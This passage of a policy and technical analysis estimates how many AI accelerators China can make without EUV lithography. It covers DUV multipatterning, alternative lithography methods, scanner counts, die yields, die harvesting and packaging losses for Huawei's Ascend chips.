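The main reply to McGuire is that China doesn't need to match Nvidia. Huawei says its goal is to meet long-term demand for computing with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. Geopolitical Monitor likewise says Beijing's immediate aim is to have domestic computing power, even if it is inefficient.

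Converting McGuire's scenarios into H100-equivalents shows how much the choice of target matters. At 0.8 of an H100 for each 910C and 0.5 for each 950, they give:

| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median case | 320,000 | 650,000 | 1 million |
| High case | 640,000 | 1.3 million | 2 million |

The median case reaches the lower threshold of one million in 2027, and the high case passes it in 2026. McGuire's forecast is therefore strong evidence that China can't match Nvidia, but it is compatible with China making a substantial supply of its own. It doesn't show that China can do so, because McGuire assumed these volumes and did not work out whether Chinese factories could produce them.

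CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, argues that what matters is instead whether China can concentrate enough computing power for one laboratory to match the American leaders. Harithas thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 processors. However, more than half of the Chinese accelerators he counted were Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market, so this is weak evidence of what China can produce domestically. He also expected the strategy to "hit a wall" once a single model needed millions of chips, possibly by 2030.

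When Schneider asked whether Nvidia's total output was the right comparison, McGuire accepted that China might be able to support one competitive AI company by giving it most of the chips. He doubted that this could last, because demand was growing faster than Chinese production. The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to his CFR analysis, while Huawei's output in his high case only triples over two years.

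This is a better argument about sufficiency than the comparison with Nvidia, but it still relies on what the richest laboratories choose to spend, which is more than a country needs to run useful models for its own companies and government. A country that wants to stay at the frontier does face a heavy burden. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that replacing a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, with more electricity and harder engineering.

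Another reply, from Liao in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, is that the fair comparison is between whole systems, such as Huawei's supernodes. McGuire mostly accepts that linking weaker chips works. When he worked on the question in government, he and his colleagues assumed that China could combine chips without losing any performance. But he argues that Huawei can't build enough of these systems. He estimates that even in the high case, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip systems and about 600 of its 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks of 72 chips.

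The two sides also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Fedasiuk and Torres wrote in July 2026 that Beijing was narrowing it and that Huawei was about to make advanced AI chips "by the millions" (*In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*). Huawei could make millions of chips and still fall further behind, as it does in McGuire's forecast.

### Where the two views part

McGuire and his opponents agree that China can make AI chips without EUV, that it will make more of them, and that each will be slower than Nvidia's best. Their disagreement comes down to nine questions:

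1. How much slower is production without EUV? Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that it takes 1.5 to 2 times as much scanner time per wafer. A much larger penalty would undermine their case.
2. How many dies on each wafer work? McGuire considers yields from 10% to 30%, and moving from one end of that range to the other triples the number of chips.
3. How many wafers would it take to reach one million H100-equivalents a year, and how many to match Nvidia?
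4. Does China have enough scanners for those wafers, and can it keep them running if ASML stops servicing them?
5. Could the state pay for the extra production, and would cleanrooms or electricity run short first?
6. At what point do extra logic dies stop adding computing power because there is too little memory or packaging to turn them into accelerators?
7. Have other states kept uneconomic production going for strategic reasons, and did they get the quantities they wanted?
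8. Would China get more computing power for its money by importing, smuggling or renting chips?
9. Will the gap with the United States keep widening, and would a substantial domestic supply still be enough if it did?

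## How much slower each non-EUV method is

Immersion DUV is the only alternative to EUV that factories use for advanced processors. Making a 7nm-class wafer with it takes about 1.4 times as many exposures as with EUV. The ratio is nearly four on the densest layers, but it is lower overall because most layers don't need EUV. Electron beams, nanoimprint and self-assembling films can form finer lines, but electron beams are hundreds of times too slow, nanoimprint leaves too many defects, and self-assembling films still need a scanner.

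### What N+3's dense layers require

The spacing of lines in a finished chip is a good clue to how the factory made them. ASML says its NXT:2000i immersion scanner can print a half-pitch as small as 38 nm in production, which is a pitch of 76 nm. Double patterning (SADP) can halve that pitch to about 38 nm, and anything tighter needs quadruple patterning (SAQP).

STEEL Team and colleagues applied this reasoning to cross-sections of the Kirin 9030, the Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. Engineers number the metal levels upwards from M0, the level nearest the transistors.

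| Part of the chip | Pitch | Pitch the scanner has to print | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | 128 nm | SAQP |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | 130 nm | SAQP |
| M1 | 38 nm | 76 nm | SADP |
| M2 | 40 nm | 80 nm | SADP |
| M3 | 44 nm | 88 nm | SADP (inferred here from the pitch) |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | 80–82 nm | one exposure |

M1 is exactly at the limit of double patterning. SMIC could not tighten it further without moving it to SAQP.

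Printing the lines takes one immersion exposure in every row. SADP then adds about three etches and SAQP about six, all done on other machines. Most of the extra scanner time goes into cutting the lines and making the holes that connect one metal level to the next. In imec's comparison for a 32 nm pitch, the cuts took three exposures, so a layer like M0 would need four in total. Cuts at 38 to 44 nm are less crowded, so one or two exposures per layer is a reasonable guess. Spacers can't form the connecting holes, so a factory divides the densest sets of holes among several masks, each with its own exposure and etch. Before 7nm production began, Harry Levinson of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries said in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* that optical scanners made good lines and that the cuts and contact holes would be the hard part.

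Each of these extra exposures also has to line up. The wires in N+3's M0 layer are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, with gaps of about 10 nm between them. If a factory aims the edge of a cut at the middle of a gap, the edge can stray only about 5 nm before it damages the next wire. Misalignment, errors in the size of the cut and uneven line spacing must all fit within that 5 nm.

Aligning layers more precisely can also slow production. ASML (2015) reported an overlay, or alignment error between layers, of 1.2 nm for the NXT:1980Di when a wafer returns to the same one of the scanner's two wafer tables. The newer NXT:1980Fi achieves 2.5 nm when different machines print the two layers, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. A factory can get tighter alignment by sending each wafer back to the same table, but wafers may then wait for one scanner while another is free.

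SMIC's process fits 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. The wires in N6's lowest metal level are spaced more widely, at about 40 nm, so they need only double patterning. Part of SMIC's density came from layout changes, such as placing electrical contacts directly above the working part of a transistor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also identified the process as N+3, and judged it significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes.

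### The source of "34 steps against nine"

A teardown shows how far apart the lines are, but it can't show how many exposures SMIC used. Most discussions rely instead on a count of 34 lithography steps without EUV and nine with it. That count comes from Martin van den Brink, then ASML's president and chief technology officer, who showed it to investors in London on 24 November 2014. His slides, *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond* (2014), give these figures:

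| Generation | Lithography steps | Overlay measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 6 | 7 |
| 20nm | 8 | 9–11 |
| 10nm | 23 | 36–40 |
| 7nm, immersion only | 34 | 59–65 |
| 7nm, EUV only | 9 | 12 |

ASML had a product to sell. On the same day, ASML (2014) announced that TSMC had ordered two EUV machines for use in production.

The slides label each step by layer, and only seven layers appear. One of them takes nine immersion exposures. With EUV, five of the layers take one exposure each and the other two take two each. The count therefore leaves out most of the chip. The 28nm row also suggests this, since it gives only six, while a 28nm process described in Stegemann (2018), *MAPPER*, used about 50 masks. Semiconductor Engineering repeated the comparison as 34 steps "at 7nm" without mentioning that it covers only seven layers, and Tom's Hardware later gave it in similar terms.

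Van den Brink was also forecasting a process that did not yet exist. His roadmap gave 7nm logic a metal pitch of 32 nm (a half-pitch of 16 nm), but TSMC's actual 7nm process had a 40 nm pitch, which is much easier to print. The forecast is closer to N+3, whose M0 pitch is 32.5 nm, although N+3's other metal levels are looser. For N+3, 34 is therefore plausible for the densest layers, though perhaps a little high. Projections from that period varied widely. In eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, van den Brink said that some layers might need as many as 13 immersion passes.

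Counting exposures across the whole wafer is more useful for estimating output. Kelvin Low of Samsung expected a 7nm chip to need 80 to 85 masks without EUV, up from 60 at 14nm and 10nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV is so difficult*. Replacing 34 of those with nine EUV exposures brings the total to 55 to 60, so the route without EUV needs 1.4 to 1.5 times as many exposures.

The gap in machine time is slightly smaller because EUV scanners are slower. The NXT:1980Di can expose 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's NXE:3800E EUV scanner can expose 220, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. At those rated speeds:

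- The seven densest layers take 7.4 minutes of scanner time per wafer without EUV and 2.5 minutes with it.
- The whole wafer, at 85 exposures without EUV, takes about 18.5 minutes, compared with 13.6 minutes with EUV.

The ratio for the whole wafer is just under 1.4, on the simplifying assumption that an immersion scanner prints all the other layers. This is slightly below Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of 1.5 to 2 times as much scanner time per wafer, so they do not appear to have understated the penalty for a process like N+3. The penalty would be larger for denser chips. According to SemiWiki, Chinese researchers extending DUV to 5nm had by 2023 considered using six masks for a single layer.

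Wafers also spend longer in the factory. Sam Wang, a consultant quoted in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, expects longer production times and lower yields. A longer process delays the first chips, but it doesn't by itself reduce monthly output. If each wafer takes two extra weeks and the factory has enough machines for every step, the same number of wafers still comes out each month. The lasting effect is that engineers learn more slowly, because they wait longer to find out whether a change has worked. imec made this point about development, which requires a very large number of test batches.

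### How many scanners a factory needs

The number of immersion scanners follows from four inputs:

scanners needed = wafer starts × immersion exposures per wafer ÷ (net wafers per hour × productive hours)

Wafer starts and productive hours have to cover the same period, such as a month. Net wafers per hour is a scanner's average in a working factory, which is well below its rated speed. ASML's record for the NXT:2000i is 4,600 wafers in a day, or 192 an hour, while running nonstop at the rated 275 an hour would give 6,600. Breakdowns explain little of the difference, since ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* reports that that model is available more than 97% of the time. Scanners also lose time between batches, and a factory that changes masks often will fall short of the record.

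For a worked case, take a factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month.

1. Each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures. That is 34 for the densest layers and an assumed 16 for moderately dense ones, while older and cheaper scanners print the rest.
2. The factory therefore needs 500,000 immersion exposures a month.
3. Each scanner averages 150 wafers an hour for 650 of the month's 730 hours, which makes 97,500 exposures.
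4. Dividing 500,000 by 97,500 gives 5.1 scanners, so the factory would buy six.

With these inputs, every additional exposure per wafer takes up about a tenth of a scanner. The answer changes as follows if one input changes at a time:

| Change | Scanners needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Scanners match ASML's record of 192 wafers an hour | 4.0 |
| Factory uses the newer NXT:1980Fi, rated at 330 an hour | 4.3 |
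| Factory uses the older NXT:1950i, rated at 175 an hour | 8.1 |
| Immersion scanners print all 85 masks | 8.7 |

The NXT:1950i's rating comes from Raaijmakers. The rows for the other two models are based on the assumption that each model loses the same share of its rated speed as the scanner in the worked case.

With EUV, the same factory would need about 1.6 immersion scanners and 1.2 EUV scanners for every 10,000 wafers a month. Without EUV, it would need roughly three and a half more immersion scanners, plus the deposition and etching machines to go with them. That is a large expense for a commercial chipmaker, but the machines are few enough that a state could consider buying them, if someone will sell and maintain them.

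### Writing with electrons

An electron-beam writer draws the pattern directly onto the wafer, without a mask. Electron beams can form much finer features than a DUV scanner can, and mask makers already use them to write masks, but they are slow. Writing one modern mask takes at least eight hours, according to *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025).

The time follows from how much electric charge the coating on the wafer needs:

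time = dose × area ÷ current

The dose is the charge per square centimetre needed to form a pattern in the coating. A typical dose might be 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 700 cm², and the beam might have to write half of it, or 350 cm². That takes 30 × 350 = 10,500 microcoulombs. A current of one microampere delivers one microcoulomb a second, so writing one layer takes 10,500 seconds, or about 2.9 hours. An immersion scanner averaging 150 wafers an hour exposes a layer in 24 seconds.

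At 10,000 wafers a month, one layer would take about 29,000 hours of writing. If each machine runs for 650 productive hours a month, that requires 45 machines. Nine dense layers would need about 400 machines.

Reducing the dose would speed up writing, but only up to a point. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, about 190 electrons land on a square 10 nm across. They arrive at random, so the number varies by about 7% from one square to the next. A lower dose increases this variation and makes the edges of the pattern rougher. Finer patterns make the problem worse, because halving a feature's width quadruples the dose needed to put the same number of electrons on it.

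The current can only be raised so far, because electrons repel each other and a stronger beam blurs. Real single-beam machines are slower than the calculation suggests. Stegemann estimates that each writes fewer than 25 full wafers a month, so one layer would need at least 400 machines.

Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company, tried to solve this by spreading the current over thousands of beams. *MAPPER progress towards a High Volume Manufacturing EBDW system*, by de Boer, Dansberg and colleagues, describes the company's 2013 plan for a machine that would write 10 wafers an hour using 13,260 beams with a combined current of 170 microamperes.

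The formula supports the plan for ten wafers an hour. Mapper's beams swept the whole wafer and switched off where the design had no pattern, so the writing time depends on the wafer's full 700 cm² area. At the 42 microcoulombs per square centimetre that Mapper used in tests, writing would take just under three minutes. Ten wafers an hour allows six minutes each, which leaves about three for loading, alignment and movement. The machine also needed a high data rate, at 3.5 gigabits a second for each beam and about 46 terabits a second in total.

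Mapper never reached that speed. Stegemann, who worked there, reported in 2018 that its machine had 65,000 small beams and came close to covering a wafer in an hour. That amounted to more than 450 wafers a month, much faster than a single beam, but a factory starting 10,000 wafers a month would still have needed about 22 machines per layer. The machine had printed lines at a half-pitch of 40 nm, which an immersion scanner can print in one exposure. Mapper planned a successor with more than a million beams that would process over 5,000 wafers a month, but went bankrupt in late 2018 before delivering one. ASML bought its patents and chose not to continue the work, which left the American company Multibeam as the only developer of multi-beam machines for printing chips, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*.

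Multibeam chose to use electrons only to cut lines that an immersion scanner has already printed. If the cuts cover only 5% of the wafer, one microampere can write a wafer's cuts in about 18 minutes, and 10,000 wafers a month would take four or five machines per layer. But the three immersion exposures that this would replace on M0 use only about 0.3 of a scanner's capacity. Electron beams might still be worthwhile if they place cuts more accurately, but they would not increase output much.

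### Stamping with nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp, called a template, into liquid resin on the wafer. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resin, then the machine lifts the template and repeats the cycle on the next part of the wafer. The template sets the resolution, so one impression can form a pattern that immersion DUV would need several exposures to make. Canon's specification for the *FPA-1200NZ2C*, the most advanced machine of this kind, lists a minimum line width of 14 nm and an overlay of 4 nm or better.

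Speed is not a serious obstacle for nanoimprint lithography. Koch and Patel report that each impression takes about 1.3 seconds and one unit can process up to 25 wafers an hour. Canon combines four units into a machine that can process up to 100. If such a machine averaged 55% of its rated speed, as assumed for the scanners, two or three could print nine dense layers on 10,000 wafers a month. Koch and Patel estimate that a four-unit machine costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner.

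Koch and Patel judged Canon's overlay about four times too large in October 2025, but newer results are much better. In March 2026, Doug Resnick of Canon's American subsidiary reported in *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* an average error of 2.2 to 2.4 nm, depending on direction, against a layer printed by immersion DUV. ASML's limit for 5nm-class logic was 2.4 nm, and *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues, 2024) gives an allowance of 2.1 to 2.8 nm for critical layers of 14 nm memory. Resnick's figures come from the manufacturer's own evaluation, and customers would have to match them on real chips.

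Wear is a bigger problem, because the template touches the wafer. Resnick gives a template life of 80 lots, or about 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Customers trying the machine told Koch and Patel that templates lasted only about 50. A mask for a conventional scanner lasts well over 100,000 wafers.

A factory making 10,000 wafers a month with nine nanoimprint layers each would use about 45 templates a month by Canon's estimate and 1,800 by its customers' estimate. Making 1,800 is feasible, since Canon's template copying machine is meant to make four an hour. Inspecting them is much harder. Koch and Patel say that checking a template takes about as long as its working life, so each four-unit imprint machine would need four inspection machines. Equipping one modern factory this way would take about as many mask inspection machines as the world makes in a year.

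Without inspection, a factory risks printing the same fault repeatedly. The template covers 26 × 33 mm, enough for two logic dies the size of the Ascend 950's, so one broken feature could ruin half the dies on every wafer until someone noticed.

Random defects are a further problem. The highest defect density Canon measured over five months was 0.03 per square centimetre, which Resnick says is good enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, a type of storage memory. Logic chips tolerate fewer defects than memory chips, which have spare circuits that can replace faulty ones. A 400 mm² logic die with nine layers printed at that defect density would have about 1.1 defects on average. If every defect were fatal, only about a third of the dies would work, before counting faults from any other step. Even for memory, *Other lithography approaches offer alternatives* (Hogan, 2025) reports that the memory maker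 Micron named defects as its biggest problem with nanoimprint, and the short life of templates as another.

Dai Nippon Printing, a Japanese company, plans to mass-produce nanoimprint templates for 1.4nm-class logic in 2027, though Tom's Hardware's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates* calls defects, overlay and throughput open questions. Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography* says that customers are making final adjustments for mass production and lists longer template life among the next goals.

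China has its own supplier of nanoimprint machines, Prinano, which delivered one to a Shenzhen maker of optical chips in June 2026, according to Huxiu's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026). The reported cost per wafer is a tenth of DUV's. However, optical chips are much easier to make than AI chips. Huxiu says nanoimprint currently suits designs with few layers to align, usually fewer than ten, and describes its use in advanced logic as exploratory.

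### Films that assemble themselves

Directed self-assembly uses molecules that arrange themselves into regular lines when heated. A scanner first prints a guide pattern, and the molecules follow it and smooth its rough edges. Florian Gstrein of Intel told Hogan that defects were not a concern, and simulations suggested the method could raise the yield of an advanced EUV process by about 10%.

Self-assembling molecules form lines at a fixed spacing, which suits memory better than the irregular layouts of logic. A factory would still need a scanner to print the guide pattern and make further exposures for the cuts. Self-assembly could improve the lines in a process without EUV, but the cuts and connecting holes take up most of the extra scanner time.

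### Which methods a state could scale

The table compares how many machines each method needs to print the seven densest layers on 10,000 wafers a month. A pass means exposing, imprinting or writing a whole wafer once. The first three rows assume 650 productive hours a month at about 55% of rated speed, and the others use Stegemann's monthly figures. The table assumes nine passes for every method except immersion DUV, as if each could print patterns as directly as EUV does.

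| Method | Passes per wafer | Passes per machine per month | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 9 | 78,000 | 1.2 |
| Immersion DUV | 34 | 98,000 | 3.5 |
| Nanoimprint, four-unit machine | 9 | 36,000 | 2.5 |
| Multi-beam writing, as Mapper planned | 9 | 5,000 | 18 |
| Multi-beam writing, as Mapper achieved | 9 | 450 | 200 |
| Single-beam writing | 9 | 25 | 3,600 |

Immersion DUV is the method a state could scale now. Its output rises roughly in proportion to the number of scanners, and SMIC already sells chips made this way.

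Electron-beam writing is too slow at any realistic budget. The table's figure of 200 machines understates the problem, because Mapper had not shown that its machine could print lines as dense as N+3's. It would take about 18,000 of these machines to supply the 11 million wafers a year that McGuire thought China would need to match Nvidia. A state could pay to develop the faster machine that Mapper planned, but the research might fail.

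A state might be able to overcome nanoimprint's template problems by paying for thousands of templates, discarding them early and accepting many ruined dies, which a commercial chipmaker would not do. It would still need far more inspection capacity and a machine accurate enough for logic chips. Koch and Patel are firmly sceptical of nanoimprint as a replacement for EUV, but they think SMIC or Huawei might try it anyway because the companies have so few alternatives.

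## How many working dies come off a wafer

Scanners set how many wafers a factory can start, but many of the dies on each wafer won't work. On SMIC's older 7nm-class process, probably only about one in five of Huawei's large AI dies has come out fully working, compared with more than half of its phone chips, mostly because the AI dies are larger. Huawei can recover part of the loss by making its dies smaller, testing them before assembly and selling some that have faults.

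### Why large dies fail more often

If the defects that ruin dies land at random on a wafer, a die twice as large catches twice as many on average, and its chance of catching none falls exponentially:

Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the yield, D is the defect density (fatal defects per square centimetre) and A is the die area in square centimetres. Engineers call this the Poisson model.

Epoch AI applies the Poisson yield formula to Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor, assuming that 70% of the dies work. Rearranging the formula gives a defect density of D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per cm². At that density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

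Real defects tend to cluster, because a scratch or a dirty patch puts many of them close together. Clustering raises the yield of large dies, since several defects land on a die that one would have killed anyway. The negative binomial model allows for this:

Y = (1 + D × A ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means heavy clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson yield. The table uses an illustrative α of 2, with D raised to 0.285 so that the phone chip still yields 70%.

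| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects | Working dies per wafer, random defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 460 | 70% | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 41% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 26% | 14 |
| Near the largest a scanner can print | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 22% | 8 |

TSMC faced the same problem. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, about 41.5% of the Nvidia dies made on TSMC's 7nm process in 2020 were free of defects. The yield for Apple's much smaller A12 phone processor was more than 90% at roughly the same defect density.

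### Dies that work but miss their targets

A die can also fail without a defect. Wires and transistors vary slightly in width across a wafer, which makes some circuits slower or leakier than others. If the slowest circuit can't run at the intended clock speed, or the die draws too much power, the maker has to reject the die or sell it as a lesser product.

The remedies differ from those for defects. The maker can lower the clock speed, which reduces performance, or raise the voltage, which increases power use. Power rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so a 5% increase in voltage adds about 10%.

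N+3 shows signs of such limits. STEEL Team and colleagues examined test results for the Kirin 9030 and found that two of its three types of processor core failed to hold their rated maximum speed. They suspected heat, power or stability problems. The tests covered working chips in phones on sale, so they don't show how many dies SMIC threw away.

Because dies can fail in these different ways, "yield" can mean the share of dies with no defects, the share that meet the full specification, or the share that Huawei can sell in some form. Press reports rarely specify which.

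### What people report about SMIC's yields

SMIC and Huawei don't publish yields for AI chips. The figures in circulation come from anonymous sources and financial analysts, often second-hand:

- **June 2024: about 20%.** The South Korean outlet ChosunBiz gave this figure for the Ascend 910B after more than half a year of mass production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Faces Production Challenges with 20% Yield Rate for AI Chip* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* doubted it, on the grounds that production at 20% would make no financial sense. That is a weak objection when the buyer cares more about supply than cost.
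- **February 2025: about 40%.** The Financial Times gave this figure for the 910C, citing two anonymous people. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relayed the report and added that Huawei was aiming for 60%.
- **Early 2025: about 20%.** Unnamed industry sources told CSIS that the Financial Times was wrong. One source said that about 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer were fully functional.
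- **Mid-2025: 25–46%.** The consultant Sam Wang gave LaPedus this range for three Huawei chips on a 7nm-class process, and 15–36% on a 5nm-class one. The three included a phone processor, which presumably accounts for the top of each range. These are calculations based on assumptions that Wang did not spell out.
- **2025: about 30%.** Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, used this figure for the Ascend 910 series, according to Saleem, in *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units*. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's AI chips to reach the same level by the end of the year. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took that forecast from an extract that someone had posted on social media.
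- **Late 2025: about 20%.** Bloomberg reported this for Cambricon's largest dies. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* points out that the failures could include dies that missed frequency or voltage targets.

SMIC's phone chip yields provide a rough check. Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen estimated in mid-2025 that SMIC's 7nm yields had reached 60–70%, in a note about phone shipments that LaPedus quotes. If that applies to a 137 mm² die, the yield for a 665 mm² die would be 8–18% under the Poisson formula and 17–26% under the clustered version. A yield of 20% is therefore about what one would expect for fully working AI dies. A yield of 40% would imply that about 80% of phone chips worked, which is higher than anyone was reporting. CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have included dies that worked with reduced performance, which seems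 the most likely explanation for the 40% figure.

Yields also improve with practice. Sankar put SMIC's 7nm yield at under 40% when production began in late 2023. For a 137 mm² die, the rise to 60–70% means defect density roughly halved in under two years. Another halving, from 0.26 to 0.13 defects per cm², would raise the yield of a 665 mm² die from 18% to 42%.

However, a state can't simply order that improvement. CSIS blames a shortage of inspection and measurement equipment for part of SMIC's difficulty. Engineers also learn slowly because turning a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors takes about eight months, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

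### Selling dies with faults

Much of an accelerator consists of identical cores, so its maker can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip, a practice called die harvesting. Most Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some computing elements disabled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) traced the practice through Huawei's technical documents. Versions of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, had 30 to 32 active cores, while versions of the 910B, which SMIC makes, had 20 to 25. CSET thought Huawei had either switched off many cores because of poor yields or designed a smaller die to save wafers. A smaller die now looks unlikely, because the 910B's die is about 666 mm² and the original's was 456 mm². But Huawei gave the 910B twice as much on-chip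 memory, which may have left less room for cores.

Huawei's documents also show the top version of the 910B going from 25 active cores to 24. A rough calculation shows why giving up one core can be worthwhile. It assumes a 665 mm² die with 25 cores of 5.7 mm² each, the size of a core on the original 910, and 0.26 random defects per cm².

| Cores that must work | Share of dies that Huawei can sell |
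|---|---|
| All 25 | 18% |
| At least 24 | 24% |
| At least 20 | 26% |

Huawei could sell over a third more dies if it gave up 4% of each die's arithmetic speed. Allowing more dead cores would add few sellable dies, because the cores cover only about a fifth of the die, so most defects land elsewhere. Spare circuits in the on-chip memory can make up for some of those defects. If half of the die's area could tolerate a defect, Huawei could sell 42% of the dies, close to the Financial Times's figure.

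A higher clock speed helps make up for the lost cores. CSET attributes half of the 910B's rated gain over the original 910 to it, but a higher speed target is harder for dies to meet. Huawei also appears to sort dies by speed. Two versions of the 910B have the same 20 active cores, but CSET estimates that one runs at 1.8 GHz and the other at 1.65 GHz.

Harvested dies also need buyers. CSIS reported little demand for Huawei's degraded chips in early 2025. That seems to have changed by 2026, when Shan and Patel found many grades of the Ascend 950 on the market.

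### Smaller dies, tested first

Huawei's switch from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950 has a larger effect than harvesting. At 0.26 random defects per cm², a wafer gives 14 working dies of the larger size, enough for seven accelerators, or 51 of the smaller size, enough for 25. Each 950 is slower, at about 0.5 of an H100 compared with 0.8 for the 910C, but the wafer still provides about 12.5 H100-equivalents instead of 5.7, before packaging losses.

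Splitting a design into smaller pieces, or chiplets, helps only if the factory tests them before joining them. The chance that two untested 400 mm² dies both work is 35% × 35%, or 12%, the same as for one 800 mm² die. Testing lets the factory discard only the bad dies and pair the good ones. It then gets 25 working pairs from a wafer, compared with eight working dies of 800 mm².

Tests on a bare die miss some faults. If 5% of the dies that pass are faulty, about 10% of two-die packages and 19% of four-die packages will fail.

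The links between chiplets also take up wafer area. Suppose a designer splits a 760 mm² chip into two 380 mm² halves and adds 20 mm² of link circuits to each, making two 400 mm² dies. A wafer would then give 25 working pairs, compared with 28 if no links were needed. The split is still well worth making, because a wafer would give only nine or ten working chips if they were left undivided.

The links between dies also use power. At an illustrative one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit, sending four terabytes a second takes 32 watts. That is modest for a processor that draws hundreds of watts, but the power rises with every die that has to exchange data with the others.

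### What packaging loses

Joining the dies and memory into one package destroys some good parts. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of Ascend 910Cs survived this stage in early 2025, and Epoch AI assumes 80%. At the 75% rate, a SMIC wafer with 16 fully working dies would provide enough pairs for eight accelerators, of which about six would survive packaging.

A failed package wastes memory as well as logic dies. Each 910C holds eight HBM stacks. If 75% of packages survive, Huawei has to start 133 to finish 100, and it loses about 67 good logic dies and 267 HBM stacks in the failures. For a company short of memory, losing the stacks may matter more than losing the dies.

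The more parts a package has, the less likely it is to survive. The 910C has ten main parts: two logic dies and eight memory stacks. If 75% of packages survive and each part fails independently, each part succeeds about 97% of the time. With 20 such parts, only 56% of packages would survive.

Huawei seems to have struggled with this step early on. Its documents for the top version of the 910C first listed 50 active cores, as expected from two 910B dies, but later versions listed 24, the same as a single die. CSET thought manufacturing problems might be the reason. Huawei eventually shipped the two-die 910C in large numbers.

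### Whether N+3 suits AI chips

Nearly all the reported yields are for N+2, the process SMIC used for the Ascend 910 series. The Ascend 950 uses the newer N+3, which has no reliable public yield figure. The closest is Sankar's estimate of below 20% for a 5nm-type pilot line in mid-2025, before mass production.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would not be viable for data center AI chips. TechInsights had taken apart a Kirin 9030 and accepted that SMIC could make production-quality phone processors, but it expected low yields on much larger dies because of DUV's limits and because the process was new. Its analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy had already predicted "significant yield challenges" from the tightly spaced wiring, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

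The prediction is reasonable for large dies. If N+3 had twice the defect density of Epoch AI's example, only 3% of 665 mm² dies would work, or two or three dies per wafer. For 400 mm² dies, the yield would be 12%, or about 18 working dies per wafer. A state that wanted the chips badly enough could accept this poor yield.

Huawei was already producing the Ascend 950 in volume in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so TechInsights's judgement makes more sense as a claim about profit. TechInsights also said that China might continue with the process out of national pride. In May, it was more optimistic, writing that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and commercial viability.

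In September 2025, before N+3 chips were on sale, Patel and colleagues argued instead that SMIC could make up for poor yields with its spare wafer capacity. They also expected small gains in yield to add a lot of output, and called their yield assumptions conservative.

Huawei plans to double the 950's performance with its next chip, the Ascend 960. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use N+3 as well, so most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more of them. If Huawei doubled the silicon, at 0.26 defects per cm² a wafer would give 12 sets of four working 400 mm² dies, or four sets of two working 800 mm² dies. If the package also had twice as many parts and survived assembly 56% of the time, only about seven of the 12 sets would become finished accelerators. Those seven would have the computing power of 14 Ascend 950s, while the same wafer could have produced about 19 Ascend 950s.

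## How many wafers frontier-scale computing takes

With the Ascend 950, China would need to start about 8,300 wafers a month to make one million H100-equivalents a year, if 35% of the logic dies work. Matching Nvidia's 2026 output would take about 191,000 wafers a month. Estimates of China's current capacity for advanced chips range from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 60,000, which is enough to make one million H100-equivalents a year but not to match Nvidia.

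### From die area to wafers a month

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

N = π × d² ÷ (4 × A) − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

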